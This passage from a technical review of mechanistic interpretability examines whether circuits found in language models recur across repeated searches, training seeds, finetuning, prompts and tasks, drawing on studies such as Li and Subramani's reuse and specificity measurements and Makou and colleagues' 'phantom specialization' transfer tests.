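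Noise should scatter the circuits found by repeated searches around one typical circuit, whereas separate routes through the model could produce distinct clusters. Méloux and colleagues sometimes found more than one peak in the distribution of overlaps for GPT-2 small. They point out that a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern, and that instability in general is consistent with several valid circuits but does not prove they exist.

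A difference between methods can look like evidence of a second mechanism, as a comparison by Seth and colleagues shows. They applied contextual decomposition, which tracks how much each component contributes to the prediction without using gradients, to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The resulting circuit was highly faithful, but its fifteen top-ranked components included none of the attention heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. Twelve of the fifteen were MLP layers, which the manual study had left running and so could not have listed. The faithful circuit also extended far beyond the top fifteen, keeping about 70% of all components. Any two circuits of that size must share at least 40% of the model's components, so the mismatch in the top fifteen is not evidence of two independent mechanisms.

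### Separately trained models

To compare different models, researchers have to match units by what they respond to or what they do, rather than by position. If two models start from different random weights, the 500th neuron in layer 10 of one has no particular relation to the neuron in the same position in the other. A Jaccard index based on the neurons' positions would therefore be close to zero even if the models worked in the same way.

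In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, correlating the activations of every pair of neurons across the models over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs, and many of these neurons had a clear interpretation. A circuit is therefore unlikely to transfer from one model to another neuron by neuron, but the other neurons might still perform the same functions in different combinations.

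The roles in a circuit can be more stable than the attention heads that perform them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities and the kinds of attention head behind them appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a role and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

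The two findings support only a weak version of Olah and colleagues' conjecture that separately trained networks form analogous circuits. The steps of a computation seem to be more similar across networks than the neurons that carry them out.

### Neurons before and after finetuning

Finetuning trains an existing model further, starting from its current weights. Each neuron keeps its position, so circuits can be compared directly before and after. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) that a Llama model and its finetuned versions used mainly the same circuit of attention heads to track which object was in which box.

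Individual neurons appear to be less stable. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares circuits of 200 neurons in two base models and in the versions trained to follow instructions. These are the numbers of neurons that both versions' circuits contained:

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 17 | 28 |
| Naming capitals | 29 | 58 |
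| Subject-verb agreement | 39 | 24 |

The study concludes that finetuning replaces most of the circuit's neurons but leaves the circuit concentrated in the same layers. But the overlap, though small, is far above chance. Llama-3.2-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, and two random selections would share only one or two, even if they were concentrated in the last three layers as these circuits are.

"Replaces" may also be too strong. A neuron that falls from 150th to 250th place drops out of a circuit of 200, even if its function hasn't changed. Some of the difference may also come from noise in the search. To separate this noise from the effect of finetuning, the search would have to be repeated on each model to check whether circuits differ more between the two models than between repeated searches of the same model. Some change in the refusal circuit is expected anyway, since models usually learn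 to refuse during instruction training.

Experiments on small networks show that two circuits for the same behaviour can differ in how well they support further training. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks to add, using learning rules that either concentrated the circuit in a few neurons or spread it over many. It then finetuned them on subtraction and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) each network needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems.

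| Starting point | Epochs |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 1,410 |
| Concentrated addition circuit | 640 |
| Distributed addition circuit | 1,540 |

Only the concentrated circuit, not the distributed one, helped the network learn faster after finetuning, and the gain was large. Although addition and subtraction can share most of the same mechanisms, much of this gain came from neurons that the concentrated circuit had left nearly unused. Faster learning is therefore not enough to show that a network has reused its old circuit.

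## Carrying a circuit over to other inputs and tasks

A search that returns the same circuit every time may still have found parts that matter for only some examples of a task, or parts that the model needs for everything it does. Li and Subramani measured both problems in five models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks:

- Adding two-digit numbers
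- Evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- The indirect-object task
- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- The easier science exam questions from a benchmark called ARC
- The harder questions from ARC

### Consistency and specificity

For each task, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. They scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit then consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of those 1,000 circuits. They measured consistency as

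reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i and S is the task's circuit. Suppose three prompts have circuits made up of neurons {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 5, 6}. Only neurons 1 and 2 appear in at least half of the circuits, so they form the task's circuit. They make up two thirds of the first two circuits and one third of the last, so reuse is 0.56.

The specificity gap is the accuracy the model loses on a task when that task's circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss on the same task when each of the other five tasks' circuits is set to zero instead. For example, if zeroing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 percentage points, and zeroing the others lowers it by 40 on average, the specificity gap is 30 points.

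| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers recur from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific to their task, but most of their neurons change from one prompt to the next.

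A reuse of 3.9% is low but far above chance. If each prompt's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of the circuits. The few neurons that do recur matter a great deal, because the results for necessity and specificity are based only on them. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's circuit contained about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit contained about 2,200. Removing just the task circuit for addition eliminated the model's accuracy on addition.

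Neurons may look less consistent than they are because the circuits are so large. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, so most of the 24,000 neurons in a 10% circuit may contribute almost nothing. Small random differences would then determine which of these neurons make the top 10%, and the reuse measure counts a marginal neuron as heavily as an essential one. Li and Subramani also tried circuits of 1% of the neurons and still found much lower reuse than for components, but even those circuits had more than 2,000 neurons.

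### Why the circuits of different tasks overlap

MLP layers account for much of the overlap between tasks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads, and a 10% circuit contains 24 of these components. On addition, the EAP-IG circuits contained an average of 23.7 MLP layers and 0.3 heads. Removing nearly every MLP layer would ruin performance on almost any task, so the lack of specificity in this model is unsurprising. The EAP-IG circuits in the Llama and Qwen models also lacked specificity, with gaps of only −0.6 to 2.7 points, even though they contained many more heads.

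The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A researcher who compares circuits from two papers could therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between mechanisms.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One head directed 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, a common pattern known as an attention sink. Another directed 74% to the body of the prompt, much of it to the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in the indirect-object task. This head may fetch whatever the current task is about, but Li and Subramani described only its attention and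 did not intervene on it to test its function.

They also checked whether the components outside the overlap were specific to one task. For each pair of tasks, they separately removed the components the circuits shared and those that only one contained. For most of the components unique to one task's circuit, removal harmed the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was addition, where removing the unique components lowered accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

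Using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons did not resolve the conflict between consistency and specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and about a tenth of the size. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, but most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. For components, reuse was at least 91% on every task.

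### Does a steady circuit mean a capable model?

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) argues that a model might generalise better if it handles every example of a task in the same way. A model that learns a separate algorithm for each input length must fail beyond some length because its capacity is limited, while a model that uses one algorithm for all lengths need not fail there.

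To measure "circuit stability", Sun divides a task into subtasks and gives every edge a score in each one, the estimated change in performance when that edge is corrupted. There is no cut-off, so every edge stays in the comparison. If c(s) is the list of edge scores for subtask s, the measure is

stability = average of ρ(c(s), c(t)) over random pairs of subtasks s and t

where ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 when two subtasks put the edges in the same order of importance. If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest average counts.

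Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. In Gemma-2-2B, subtasks with a correlation above 0.6 formed about five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. This is a bad sign, because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the answer. The model's accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20%.

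Whether a circuit should change between inputs depends on the task. Sun tested the model phi-1.5 on logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that contain only "not" and a truth value, parentheses don't affect the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits when Sun added them, and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should process the two versions differently. The circuits again differed, but accuracy was much steadier.

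Unstable circuits and mistakes were correlated in these experiments, but the mistakes could have caused the instability. When a model rarely gives the right answer, corrupting an edge may affect performance only slightly or erratically, which would make the ranking of edges less reliable. Sun also found that asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step increased both their accuracy and the stability of their circuits on questions about sports. But the "subtasks" in that experiment were five random parts of one dataset. Sun acknowledges that comparing them in some sense measures the variance of the scores, rather than whether the model uses the same method for different kinds of question.

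Li and Subramani's results from the training of OLMo-2-1B weaken the case for a simple link between consistency and ability. They found circuits of components at ten points in a training run of about 4 trillion tokens, and counted only components that appeared in at least 95% of a task's prompts. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67%, then fell to between 0% and 26% for the rest of the main training phase. The model was most consistent when it could barely do most of the tasks, perhaps because it had not yet learned to treat different prompts differently.

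In the final phase, which used curated data, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38% to 98%, and reuse rose to between 30% and 33%. Reuse on the indirect-object task fell to 7%. Sun compares averages over subtasks, while Li and Subramani compare single prompts, so the two studies measure different things. Still, a high score on either measure is not enough to show that a model has learned a task.

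### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can also do the same thing with different parts. Sun accepts this but still counts it as instability, arguing that duplicate mechanisms make a model more complex than necessary. Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different compute different things.

Makou and colleagues used a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the sixth. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and drew all the words in a prompt from one band. They used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across the bands. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The rule is the same in every condition, so there is no obvious reason for the model to use separate mechanisms.

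Running ACDC on three sets of prompts for each condition in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in every model except the smallest.

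Makou and colleagues then examined what the differing edges did. They started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97. In the other models, transfer efficiency was between 0.81 and 0.96. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The edges that seemed to belong to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common words. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". Only about 1% of the condition-specific edges appeared in all three searches for their condition.

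The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but accuracy was only 71.7% in the other direction. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. A second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, supports that explanation, because its circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and the difference between the two directions reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99.

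Makou and colleagues also looked for separate mechanisms without using the circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with that of a prompt from a different band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weak evidence against separate mechanisms, because the replacement worked best in late layers, where the vector may already contain the answer, however the model found it.

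The transfer test can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. In the small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained to follow two rules, the average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The copying result is therefore good evidence that circuits with different edges can share a mechanism. To find out whether two circuits do, a researcher has to run each one on the other's prompts.

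### One task, several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues ran this kind of test on variants of familiar tasks and found that many circuits did not transfer. They had shown that a single circuit can combine the mechanisms of two tasks, and they suspected that one task might also contain several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping the relation between question and answer. For example, the indirect-object task had versions with three people instead of two and with single letters instead of names.

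For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested it on new prompts from the other variants:

shortfall of i on j = faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j

They counted a transfer as a failure only if this shortfall was larger than random variation in the test prompts could explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

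| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms within one task. One-way transfer is more ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for adding three numbers worked on sums of two, but a circuit for adding two did not work on sums of three. That result could arise without two separate ways of adding. The totals depend heavily on the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs.

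Circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of sequence variants. This agrees with Makou and colleagues' findings, since continuing a repeated sequence is very similar to their copying task. On the box task, however, a circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

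Edge overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

Finding a separate circuit for each variant requires knowing which variant each prompt belongs to. Rai and colleagues avoid this requirement by clustering the prompts by their edge scores, although they helped the method by setting the number of clusters to the number of variants. In the seven pairs without transfer, all the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the box prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected from random assignment. The circuits found on these clusters clearly divided the variants in four of the seven pairs, whereas random splits produced a boundary in two. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters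 as hypotheses about mechanisms.

### What gets lost when positions are pooled

Most circuit searches average over prompts and combine all the token positions within each prompt. ACDC, as Makou and colleagues used it, either keeps or removes each edge at all positions. EAP-IG, as Li and Subramani used it, adds up a component's scores over all positions. Either choice can hide how the model does a task.

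Suppose an edge carries the information that the subject is plural, and the model uses it at the fourth token in one sentence template and at the ninth in another. A pooled circuit found on the first template keeps the edge at every position, so it will also work on the second. A circuit that kept the edge only at the fourth token would fail there. Pooling is reasonable if the edge does the same job at both positions, but an attention head can do different jobs at different positions, and the pooled circuit would not distinguish them.

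Scores can also cancel across positions, as they can across prompts. If a head's output at one position makes the right answer more likely and its output at another makes it less likely by the same amount, the search will discard the head, even though changing its output at either position alone would affect the prediction.

Makou and colleagues acknowledge that pooling may have made their circuits seem to transfer better than they do. Their clean and corrupted prompts differ at only five positions, which limits the problem, but attention can also bring in information from earlier positions. They compared how the scores of shared edges were distributed over the five positions and found slightly more difference between frequency bands than between repeated searches. The gap in cosine similarity was statistically significant but only 0.002 to 0.006.

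Position-aware discovery, which Haklay and colleagues developed in 2025, avoids pooling by treating an edge separately at each position. This could require up to 21 times as many decisions for Makou and colleagues' prompts, which have 21 tokens. The method also requires a way to match positions across prompts, because the ninth token may be a verb in one sentence and a name in another.

### Parts that carry over between tasks

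Some evidence suggests that models reuse particular parts for different tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one for the indirect-object task and one for questions about the colours of objects. The tasks seem quite different, but their circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. Merullo and colleagues took this as evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm.

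Li and Subramani object that the heads might be necessary for every task. Their component circuits overlapped even for addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. A fair test would therefore include a third, unrelated task. But the objection is weaker for attention heads than for MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, only three of the 672 heads were in the circuits for all six tasks, compared with half of the 28 MLP layers. The 78% overlap is therefore unlikely to come entirely from heads that every task needs, although GPT-2 Medium may differ from Llama.

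The clearest example of reuse at the level of neurons comes from work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), which Shilov and colleagues describe. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition in base 10. The model uses the same neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. They first located directions in the model's activity that causally affect its answers to arithmetic problems, then selected neurons whose output vectors align with those directions.

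The neurons fall into groups that represent numbers using different periods. A group with a period of 2 can distinguish odd from even numbers, and one with a period of 10 can represent the last digit. If someone asks for the month six months after August, base-10 addition gives 8 + 6 = 14, and another part of the model would have to turn 14 into February.

Shilov and colleagues checked their attribution scores against these neurons and recovered 61% to 93% of them. This is some independent support, since one method starts with directions that carry the answer and the other with the gradient of the prediction.

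The addition neurons also show how a mechanism can carry over to another task when the whole circuit does not. To answer a question about months, the model must convert a name into a number, add, and convert the result back into a name, while an ordinary sum requires only the addition. The two circuits could therefore have a low Jaccard index even though they use exactly the same neurons to add.

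### How low reuse can coexist with recurring groups

Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across the examples of a task, while Shilov and colleagues found thousands of neuron communities that recur across prompts. Both results can be true because a task can contain many narrower patterns, each with its own reliable group of neurons.

Suppose a task has ten equally common kinds of prompt, and each prompt's circuit contains 1,000 neurons. Forty of these neurons are in every circuit, and each kind of prompt has its own 960 that all prompts of that kind share. Across the whole task, only the 40 common neurons appear in at least half of the circuits, so reuse is 4%. Among prompts of one kind, it is 100%. Reuse measured across a whole task can therefore be low even when the kind of prompt fully determines which neurons are in the circuit.

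Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that models do arithmetic with many small sets of neurons that apply separate rules of thumb, such as detecting that a number lies in a certain range. Two addition problems with numbers in different ranges may therefore use partly different neurons.

Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in the features that Gemma 2 2B uses for the indirect-object task. When they removed the 256 features that recurred across at least half of the prompts, the model still chose the right name every time. When they instead removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change with the prompt. But the second intervention removed about 1,100 to 3,100 features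 per prompt, so some of the larger drop may come from removing more features.

A narrow pattern can also appear across different tasks. One of Shilov and colleagues' communities, made up of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, affects addition in ordinary prose. In a text that reports 43 active cases, "40 at the border and", the model predicts "three" with the community and "four" without it. A researcher who collected prompts by task would probably not have included this sentence in a dataset of sums.

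Li and Subramani measure reuse, which is how much of each prompt's circuit is common to the task. Shilov and colleagues search for communities, which can be any groups that recur, even if they make up a tiny part of each circuit. Shilov and colleagues' results therefore don't show that the other 96% of the neurons in Li and Subramani's circuits belong to narrower groups. Many of those neurons could be in the circuits only because of noise in the attribution scores.

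A direct test would measure reuse separately for each narrow kind of prompt, using circuits much smaller than a tenth of the model. Reuse should rise sharply within each kind and stay high on new prompts if the neurons follow narrower patterns, but remain low if most of them are noise.
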